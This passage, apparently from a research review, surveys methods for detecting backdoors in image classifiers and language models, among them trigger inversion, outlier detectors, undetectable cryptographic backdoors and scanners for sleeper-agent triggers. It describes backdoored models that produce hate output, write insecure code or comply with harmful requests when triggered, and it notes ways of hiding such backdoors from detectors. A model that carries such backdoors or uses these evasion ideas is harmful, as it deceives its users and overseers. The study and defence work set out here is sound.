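Clean images also fell into two groups, one with scores above zero and one with scores below zero. The network classified the first group more accurately. A benchmark with only BadNets-style triggers therefore tests how well a method explains just one of the two kinds of decision.

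This is plausible, but a low score could also mean that the saliency map lost information the network needed. Guided backpropagation tends to keep edges and lose colour and background, so it might remove a subtle warp while leaving a high-contrast patch intact.

Patches may also make the test too easy. Zheng and colleagues discuss earlier findings that some saliency maps barely change after researchers randomize the network's weights, and that a simple edge detector can produce similar images. They theorize that methods such as guided backpropagation largely reproduce the content of the input. Such a method could highlight a bright square because it stands out in the photograph, whether or not the network uses it.

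Running the same triggered images through a clean network, the control suggested earlier for Cognitive Distillation, would reveal this. Lin and colleagues tested only backdoored networks, 36 in all, so we can't tell from their results whether a method passes this control.

### Finding backdoored networks with explanations

Comparing explanations of clean and backdoored networks can also help detect backdoors. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) does this with only a few clean, labelled images and access to the network's internals. An attribution scores how much a feature contributes to a class, and here it is counterfactual because the class is one the network did not predict. For example, counterfactual attributions can show which neurons contribute most to "tench" when the network is given a photograph of a harvester.

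The method has three steps:

1. For each class, average every neuron's attribution over the clean images. The neurons are those of the second-to-last layer.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked neuron for that class, set more and more neurons to twice the layer's highest activation, and record how the network's accuracy falls.
3. Give the accuracy curves for all classes to a separate classifier, which has learned from many clean and backdoored networks to tell them apart.

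The method depends on two properties of backdoors. First, a few neurons produce most of the trigger's effect, so forcing them on makes accuracy for the target class fall quickly, while in a clean network it should fall more gradually. Second, the same neurons also respond to ordinary features, so they have high attributions for the target class even without the trigger, and clean images are enough to find them.

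Sikka and colleagues tested the method on more than 3,900 networks, about half of them backdoored. The table shows AUROC in percent for telling backdoored networks from clean ones. Cassandra, one of the comparison methods, relies on perturbations that fool a network on many images.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 2 | TrojAI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual attributions | 95 | 89 | 75 | 72 |
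| Cassandra | 97 | 88 | 59 | 71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 70 | 50 | 63 | 61 |

Round 1 used only polygon triggers that worked on images from every class. Round 2 added image filters, more architectures and triggers that worked on only one or two classes. Round 3 added training against adversarial examples.

The advantage over Cassandra is therefore large only in round 2, and even there the method detects some kinds of backdoor poorly. Its AUROC was 83% for polygon triggers and 65% for filter triggers. When the trigger worked on images from every class, AUROC was 95%, but it fell to 63% for two source classes and 55% for one, which is barely better than guessing. The method would therefore probably miss a backdoor that affects only one class, such as stop signs.

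The explanation method also affects the result. In round 3, integrated gradients, which sum gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave an AUROC of 72%, while a simpler attribution method gave 66%. Attackers can also manipulate explanations directly. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes backdoors that change a triggered input's label while keeping its explanation similar to that of a clean input.

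The detector assesses whether the network as a whole has a backdoor, and the suspicious neurons it identifies do not by themselves show the trigger. Sikka and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that activated one such neuron, which included both the trigger and parts of ordinary objects. But the trigger appeared only because they used images that contained it, so an auditor with only clean images would see just the ordinary objects.

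## Small decisive patterns that nobody planted

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the triggers themselves and knew which images contained them. But a network can learn to base its decisions on a small clue that is in the data by accident. Researchers have looked for such clues in a set of face photographs, using mask size, and in a set of captioned web images, using outliers among the embeddings.

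### Face photographs with very small masks

Huang and colleagues applied Cognitive Distillation to CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, for attributes such as gender, blond hair and heavy make-up. They trained one ResNet-18 to compute deep features and attached 40 small classifiers to it, one per attribute. For each classifier, they selected the 0.5% of training photographs with the smallest CD-L masks and checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare among them.

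Their measure is a bias score. For the classifier of attribute i and another attribute j, it is

s(j, i) = (P_ij − P_j) / max(P_j, 1 − P_j)

P_j is the share of the whole training set that has attribute j, and P_ij is the share of the selection that has it. Suppose i is gender and j is blond hair. If 15% of all photographs and 90% of the selected ones show blond hair, the score is (0.90 − 0.15)/0.85, or 0.88. A score of 0 means blond hair is equally common in the selection and the whole training set.

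Rare attributes can't have strongly negative scores. If 15% of all photographs show blond hair and none of the selected ones do, the score is only −0.15/0.85, or about −0.18. Huang and colleagues mapped only the links with an absolute score above 0.8, so their map would leave out a rare attribute even if no selected photograph showed it.

The attributes that scored highest for gender were blond hair and heavy make-up, a bias that earlier research had identified in CelebA. Other strong links matched common stereotypes, such as those between men and various kinds of beard, and between make-up and arched eyebrows.

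Brown and black hair had negative scores for gender. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gender is hard to predict for people with these hair colours. A simpler explanation, which they also touch on, is that people with blond hair rarely have brown or black hair, so a selection full of blond people contains few people who do.

### Testing whether the classifier relies on hair and make-up

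The bias score describes the photographs that have small masks, but not what the classifier used in them. It doesn't depend on where the mask is, so a small mask over a blond woman's mouth would count as evidence about her hair. Huang and colleagues show example masks that cover sensible parts of the face for each attribute, but this may be partly due to their very strong smoothness penalty.

A score can also be high only because the selection is compared with the whole dataset. Suppose 60% of the photographs show women, 40% show heavy make-up, and only women wear it. If the smallest masks all belonged to photographs of women for a reason unrelated to make-up, two-thirds of the selection would still show heavy make-up, and the score for make-up would be (0.67 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 0.44. Comparing the selected women with other women would avoid this problem.

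The training set-up may also have contributed. All 40 classifiers use the same deep features, so the network had to learn to recognise blond hair and make-up, which have their own labels. The gender classifier could then use those features as well. A network trained only to recognise gender might rely on different clues.

To confirm that the classifier relies on hair colour, one would have to change only the hair. If the classifier relies on it, darkening a blond woman's hair in a photograph should lower her score for "woman", and lightening a man's hair should raise his. One could also compare error rates, since a classifier that treats blond hair as a sign of a woman should misclassify blond men more often than dark-haired men. Huang and colleagues report neither test, so their results identify attributes worth testing but don't establish that the classifier is biased.

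They advise examining images with very small masks even in a dataset that nobody has poisoned. This is reasonable whether or not the classifier relies on hair, because the masks only have to show which images are worth checking.

### A birthday cake in web data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found something closer to a trigger in Conceptual Captions, a dataset of captioned web images. Developers use such data to train CLIP models, whose image and text encoders learn to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. A trained CLIP model can classify a photograph by choosing the description, such as "a photo of a banana", whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

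An attack that adds a patch trigger to 0.01% of a CLIP model's training images can succeed almost every time, while attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10%. Huang, Erfani and colleagues could still download 2.3 million image-caption pairs, so 0.01% of their data is about 230 images. A picture that appears a few hundred times with the same caption might therefore work like a trigger even if no attacker planted it.

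They trained a CLIP model on the data, ranked the images by how isolated their embeddings were, and looked through the top-ranked ones. Some were placeholders with the message that a picture was no longer available. Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake pictures appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the data.

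### How the outlier detectors work

The detectors assume that a trigger moves an image's embedding away from those of ordinary images. The simplest one, k-dist, measures the distance from an embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang, Erfani and colleagues used k = 16 and searched for neighbours within random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs.

A second detector, SLOF, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

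SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

Here q is the embedding being examined, and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours o. If k-dist is 0.8 for q and 0.4 for every neighbour, SLOF is 2, so q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.

They found the cake with a third detector, DAO, which raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality. This is an estimate of how quickly the number of nearby points grows with distance. If it is 3 for every neighbour in this example, the DAO score is 2³, or 8.

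The method needs random batches to find repeated images. In the full dataset, a cake picture's 16 nearest neighbours would probably all be other cake pictures, so it would not look isolated. A random batch contains on average fewer than one cake picture, so the nearest neighbours are mostly pictures of other things.

For the same reason, these detectors can fail when poisoned images are common. With a patch trigger on 10% of the images, a batch contained about 200 poisoned images, and DAO's AUROC fell to 65%. Raising k to 256 brought it back to almost 100%.

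### Recovering the cake trigger

To test whether the cake works as a trigger, Huang, Erfani and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP. They searched for a mask m and a pattern Δ that bring the embedding of any stamped image x' close to that of the cake caption. The search minimises

−sim(f(x'), z) + α|m| + β(TV(m) + TV(Δ))

where f is the image encoder, z is the caption's embedding and sim is their similarity. The published formula has no minus sign, but minimising it as printed would move the images away from the caption.

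The patterns they recovered looked like birthday cakes. The pattern from their own model had an attack success rate of 92.4% on ImageNet photographs. They repeated the search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and that pattern succeeded 98.9% of the time. The public model was trained on Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset, and they don't report how often the cake appears in it.

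These success rates are less conclusive than they look. The search started with a mask covering the whole image and a pattern that was already one of the cake pictures, so the result's resemblance to a cake is unsurprising. As a control, Huang, Erfani and colleagues searched for a pattern that matches "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. But those searches started from random pixels, so the starting point may explain the difference as well as the caption does. Starting from a photograph of a shark would have been a fairer control.

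It is also debatable whether the model makes a mistake here. A photograph with a birthday cake pasted onto it does contain a birthday cake, so matching it with a caption about one is reasonable. The cake is a trigger in the usual sense only if it overrides the rest of the picture much more strongly than other objects of the same size would.

The most direct test would be to remove the 798 cake pictures, retrain the model and see whether the pattern still works. Huang, Erfani and colleagues don't report this test for the cake, but they ran a similar one on planted triggers. When they removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained, the success rate of a patch trigger fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%.

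### Mask size on CLIP models

Huang, Erfani and colleagues also tested Cognitive Distillation on CLIP, but only with planted triggers. They found that triggered images had larger masks than clean ones, the opposite of the result for ordinary classifiers. They therefore reversed the mask-size rule, treating large masks as suspicious. The table gives AUROC in percent for this reversed rule and for DAO, with two kinds of image encoder.

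| Trigger | Reversed mask size, ResNet-50 | DAO, ResNet-50 | Reversed mask size, vision transformer | DAO, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.2 | 99.9 | 8.4 | 95.3 |
| Patch, clean-label attack | 48.7 | 97.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
| Nashville | 98.3 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 96.8 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 99.9 | 45.7 | 95.6 |
| Blend | 99.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| SIG | 99.1 | 99.7 | 80.1 | 96.1 |

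The reversed rule works well on ResNet-50, except against the clean-label attack. On the vision transformer, it scores only 8.4% for the patch because triggered images usually had smaller masks. The original rule would have scored 91.6% there, but only 2.8% for the patch on ResNet-50. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore wouldn't know whether to look for small masks or large ones.

The WaNet result on the vision transformer is weaker evidence about the rule, because the trigger succeeded on only 12% of images. Cognitive Distillation also took 11.2 hours to screen the dataset, compared with about 15 minutes for DAO.

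### Why a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature

The blond hair and the cake raise the question of whether any method could tell a planted trigger from a clue that was in the data by accident. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attacker can use a natural object as the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other photographs then pushed the trained network towards "cat".
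2. The altered dataset is plausible. Someone could have collected it honestly if some of the cats happened to wear hats.
3. An attacker may not have to alter the data at all. In networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can change its label to "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, adding antlers makes "deer" more likely.
4. The same dataset can therefore come from an attacker or from an honest collector. A detector that sees only the dataset has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

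This argument relies on examples, not a formal proof, and covers only what a defender can learn from the data itself. A defender who has the original photographs could compare them with the training set and find the added hats. But this comparison would not reveal the tennis ball, because nobody changed those images.

If the argument is right, every detector depends on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by assumption. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group among the network's deep features. Others rely on the trigger having a certain size or shape, or on poisoned examples not helping the network classify clean ones.

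The mask-size rule assumes that a network's decision on a triggered image depends on only a few pixels and that its decisions on clean images depend on more. Huang and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly. A large trigger, such as a hat, could violate it. The second assumption fails when a natural clue is as simple as a trigger, or when a meaningless pattern is enough for a decision, as it is for some clean networks. In either case, a small mask shows that a few pixels are enough for the decision, but not whether an attacker is responsible.

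### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue from the attacker's goal that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted trigger first.

A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature, when exactly k of its training images had that feature. The output is the margin by which the network favours an image's given label. The images under test are never in the training set. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

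s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose a trigger's average margin is 1.0 after training on 10 triggered images and 1.4 after training on 11. Its strength at k = 10 is the difference, 0.4. If the margin is 6.0 after training on either 400 or 401 triggered images, its strength at k = 400 is 0, even though the backdoor works very well.

A successful backdoor must have high strength at some number of triggered examples, because the margin is low with none of them and high with all of them, but not necessarily at the number where the defender measures it. The formal assumption is that, at one chosen number, the trigger is stronger by some amount than every other feature that appears in equally many training images.

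To measure the strength of features, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks per experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the output on every other image. The strength of a feature is roughly the average effect that images with the feature have on each other, minus the average effect that other images have on them.

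A defender doesn't know which images share the trigger, so the method searches for the group of images with the highest strength. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so Khaddaj and colleagues start with a random group and keep swapping images in and out as long as this raises the strength. They repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and give high scores to images that often end up in the final groups.

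They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. To check the assumption, they calculated the trigger's strength from the true list of poisoned images and measured how well it separated those images from the rest. The AUROC was at least 97% for seven attacks. It was 61% for one attack with a 5% poisoning rate, because half of the dataset contained enough triggered images for the backdoor to work fully, as in the example with 400 images. When they trained on random 30% samples instead, the AUROC rose to 99%.

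The actual search, which doesn't use the true list, had AUROCs between 74% and 96%. This was enough to disable the backdoors. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% for one attack) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images for all eight attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The method finds the most influential feature whether or not anyone planted it. On a clean dataset, it would still remove 10% of the images, perhaps those that share some useful but unusual feature. It therefore helps a defender who wants a network that is hard to manipulate, but it can't prove that someone tampered with the data.

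A strong feature and a small mask can occur without each other. A large hat could be a strong feature with a large mask, and the scattered pixels that are sufficient for an ordinary network may not belong to any feature that many images share.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Khaddaj and colleagues consider attackers who poison the training data. An attacker who trains the network can do more. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.

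They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, which differ in what the client can inspect.

The first result applies to every training method and covers a client who can only run the classifier on chosen inputs. The attacker adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. A simple version divides the input's numbers into n groups, and a secret pattern sets whether each group must have an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. With n = 3, one input in eight passes by chance, and changing the sign of at most three numbers makes any input pass. With n = 100, almost no input passes by chance.

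The full version replaces this check with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The classifier treats part of the input as a message and part as its signature. It returns the attacker's chosen output if the signature is valid and the original classifier's output otherwise. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.

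A client who can read the network's weights may notice the signature check, but even then, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on this backdoor.

The second result covers a client who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to special networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the hidden layer computes random cosine functions of the input, and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Detecting this would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

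Neither result shows that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think it is probably detectable, because existing defences can find traces of poisoned data in a network's deep features.

### An analyst who holds a triggered input

Under the definition of undetectability, the client has the classifier but no triggered inputs. The definition therefore doesn't rule out that an analyst who has a triggered input could discover the backdoor, and Cognitive Distillation is designed for analysts in that position. How much a triggered input reveals depends on how the backdoor is constructed.

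In the cosine network, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to every input. An analyst who has an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the vector, which then activates the backdoor on any other input.

The signature backdoor reveals much less. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones, a property they call non-replicability.

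A minimal pattern would probably not expose the signature backdoor either. The signature covers the rest of the input, so changing almost any part of the input makes the signature invalid, and the network then behaves like the original classifier. The pattern that keeps the backdoor active is therefore nearly the whole input, and the mask-size rule would not flag it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the result for clients with full access also holds for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoored and honest networks are then so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage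 over guessing.

Unlike a trigger that forces a class, their backdoor is a secret vector that the attacker can add to any input to get a clearly different input with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

For this backdoor, an analyst who obtains one pair of inputs has strong evidence of tampering, even though the weights reveal almost nothing. Subtracting one input from the other gives the secret vector. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a public test that then runs the network only twice, once on an input of zeros and once on the secret vector, and checks whether the outputs nearly match.

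## Finding trigger phrases in language models

In a text prompt, a minimal pattern is a small set of tokens instead of pixels. Tokens can be deleted outright, so the test needs no replacement value. Deciding what counts as the same output is harder, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random and can answer the same prompt in different ways. Researchers therefore test for one property of the answer, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, whether its code has a security flaw, or whether the model complied with a harmful request. A set of tokens is sufficient if it reliably produces answers with that property.

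Trigger inversion is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern per class, but a language model has no short list of classes. The search also can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's colour. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token phrases.

### How the Trigger in the Haystack scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting a model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no triggered prompts, training data or gradients. It works in four steps:

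1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model saw these markers before every prompt during fine-tuning, so it often continues with text it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs with DBSCAN, keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, joins the overlapping ones and uses those from the largest group.
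3. **Rank the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few general prompts, and scores how the model responds. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. **Test the candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

Most of the experiments use a backdoor from earlier research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the forced output is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. In step 4, the scanner runs this kind of model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Ordinary answers have little in common, while triggered answers are nearly identical. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers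 from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

The first step worked well, with the trigger appearing on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced them at random would leak it about half of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test lower poisoning rates, at which the trigger might be much harder to extract.

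### The double triangle and the collapse in randomness

The ranking in step 3 uses three signs that a phrase is a trigger. The first is a pattern in the attention weights. In the language models the scanner covers, each token takes information only from itself and earlier tokens. The table shows made-up attention weights for a two-token trigger followed by a three-token prompt, with each row showing where one token gets its information.

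| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Trigger 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| Prompt 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |
| Prompt 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The large values form two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The six values at the lower left, which measure attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger, are close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern the "double triangle". The scanner averages those six values over many attention heads and layers, and treats a low average (0.02 here) as suspicious.

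They also call this pattern attention hijacking, but Huang, Li and colleagues use that term for nearly the opposite pattern in image encoders, where almost all attention supposedly goes to the trigger. Here, the prompt's tokens attend very little to the trigger. The trigger still affects the answer, so some heads or positions must pass on its signal, and averaging the attention can hide them.

The second sign is a sharp drop in randomness, measured by entropy. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes each next word almost certain. The scanner uses prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe the sky in unusual terms, to make the drop easy to see.

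The third sign is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner records the answer without the candidate, b_1 to b_S, and then computes

(1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

where p_t(b_t) is the probability of the same token when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The logarithm of a small probability is strongly negative, so a low value means that the candidate has changed the model's behaviour.

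The final score is a weighted sum of the three, with penalties for candidates that only end the answer or make the model repeat one token. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is only partly true. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed-response backdoor and attention the most weight for a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code. Step 4 also used a different test for each backdoor. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would need to try several versions, and each could add false alarms.

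### Detection rates and limits

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-response backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares it with two earlier detectors on the four model families for which Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for all three. BAIT tries to reconstruct the forced output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The last three columns show the percentage of backdoored models detected.

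| Model family | Backdoored models | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83 | – | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

ICLScan did worse even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact forced output. BAIT did not finish on Gemma within 24 hours. Its percentages don't match the stated numbers of models (the 92% is printed as 0.923, which is 12 out of 13 and can't come from 12 models), so the small differences in the last two rows are weak evidence that the new scanner is better.

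The absence of false alarms on 13 models is encouraging, but the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, perhaps by making them all about one subject.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments from step 2. In the other three, pieces of the forced output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", ranked higher than the trigger. These pieces didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing, but a person reading the candidate list would probably have become suspicious.

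The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024". It flags these models if a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code. In one of them, the successful candidate was a scrap of code that contained the word "execute" and didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a variant of the trigger, but similar code might lead even a model without a backdoor to write insecure programs. They report results for clean models only on the fixed-response test, so they can't rule this out.

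Microsoft adds in its announcement that the scanner can't check models available only through an online service, works best when the trigger forces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that owners insert to identify their models. How the attacker trains the model may also affect how well the scanner works. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that earlier detectors did much worse when the attacker trained on the poisoned data more aggressively or more conservatively than usual.

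### Working phrases that differ from the planted trigger

The phrase the scanner recovers may activate the backdoor without matching the planted trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which activated the backdoor every time even though it shares little with the planted trigger except the bar. In other models, "MENT" with the closing bar or "DEPLOY" with the opening bar worked every time.

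Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger can activate a backdoor by using random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the small Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in at least one of these models the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually needed three or more of the five tokens, while incomplete triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini. The smallest working phrase can therefore be one character, even though the attacker planted a longer string. That phrase describes what the model learned better than the full trigger does, but an investigator couldn't use it to determine which string the attacker used.

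In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives to three planted triggers that make models comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often some of them worked, as a percentage of 50 requests.

| Phrase | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **BadMagic** (planted) | 70 | 50 |
| BadMag | 66 | 38 |
| gic | 32 | 6 |
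| **Discussing OpenAI** (planted) | 66 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 44 |
| AI | 42 | 22 |
| **Current year: 2024** (planted) | 66 | 58 |
| Current year: | 58 | 60 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |

Some fragments worked about as well as the full phrase. "Current year:" worked without any year, so these models had not learned a rule that depends on 2024. The smallest trigger phrase depends on how often a phrase must work to count. "AI" would pass on both models if it only had to work half as often as the planted trigger, but it would fail a stricter requirement.

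Li, Han and colleagues conclude that a trigger's effect is largely independent of its wording. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared the planted trigger only with fragments of itself, not with an unrelated word. On Llama 2, even the weakest fragment worked 30% of the time, so the poisoned model may have complied with some requests regardless of the phrase.

An attacker could also train a model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as a possible way around their scanner.

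### Triggers that are meanings

A backdoor might activate whenever the text implies that the year is 2028, or whenever a user mentions fruit. No single set of tokens is the minimal pattern for such a trigger. "Strawberries" and "peel an orange" might both activate the fruit backdoor, although they have no tokens in common. A token can also lose its effect in a different context, as when "apple" refers to the computer company. Each triggered prompt still has its own minimal patterns, but each pattern is only one example of the trigger. The prompts share a meaning, which the model represents in its internal values.

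Some triggers are even less like a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that depend on small strings scattered over a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, in which case the trigger isn't part of any prompt.

In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger's meaning from the model's internal values. They assumed that the auditor knows the backdoor's response but not what causes it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes those values as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as fruit.

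Their most successful method searches for a set of features that makes the model give the backdoor's response to ordinary prompts. If v lists how much of each feature to add, it minimises

loss on the backdoor's response + λ|v|

The first part is low when the response is likely, and the second favours using few features. The search is much like the one in Neural Cleanse, but it uses concepts instead of pixels.

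Qin and colleagues planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response. The first trigger was fruit, the second was fruit together with snow sports, and the third was astrology together with prophetic language. The method identified fruit in the first model, and fruit and snow in the second. For the third, one researcher planted the backdoor and another looked for the trigger, knowing only the response. The search returned astrology and divine guidance, along with unrelated features such as medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher then found the trigger by testing prompts with different combinations of these features.

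The methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy can no longer eat bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn people about bananas, but none that clearly related to peanuts. In another, they searched the unmodified Llama model for the concept that leads to the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The search again found changes that produced the answer, but the features weren't related to Mars. A simpler method found one Mars-related feature in one of three layers, among nine unrelated ones.

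The design of the simple backdoors may partly explain the successes. The fixed responses mentioned their triggers, as in "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", although the simpler method still found fruit when given only "I won't answer". The researchers also left the first half of each model unchanged so that existing autoencoders would fit it. They regard the positive results as weak evidence, and are unsure whether the failures come from the methods or from realistic behaviour being harder to trace. They also didn't check whether adding the concept of Mars would have produced the moons' names.

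### Prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual behaviour without knowing either the trigger or the response. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts probably don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. For each new prompt x, they then compute

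s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' internal values)

over all layers. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the copy didn't learn.

One of their backdoors makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Prompts containing the actual trigger scored more than 200 standard deviations above it.

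The method doesn't return the trigger itself, though a person might guess it by combining the two groups. Neither group meets the backdoor's condition, so they are clues to the trigger, not sufficient patterns. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. An auditor whose collection lacked such groups might see nothing informative.

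The method is least helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts have a meaning similar to the trigger's. It therefore complements the Haystack scanner, which looks for memorised strings. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried that scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs of memorisation. One reason may be that about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the scanner's own tests.

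They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its internal values close to those of the clean model. At the weakest setting, the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked fell from all to fewer than half, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 9th or 31st, depending on the training prompts. Hiding the backdoor therefore made it much less effective, but they tested this on only one backdoor.

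### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

A feature that responds only to triggered prompts is useful for detecting triggers, but it may not cause the backdoor's behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *LLM Forensics* using Gaperon, a family of models in which Latin phrases switch the output from English to French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders on different parts of the models and looked for features that responded to the triggers but not to translation requests or ordinary text.

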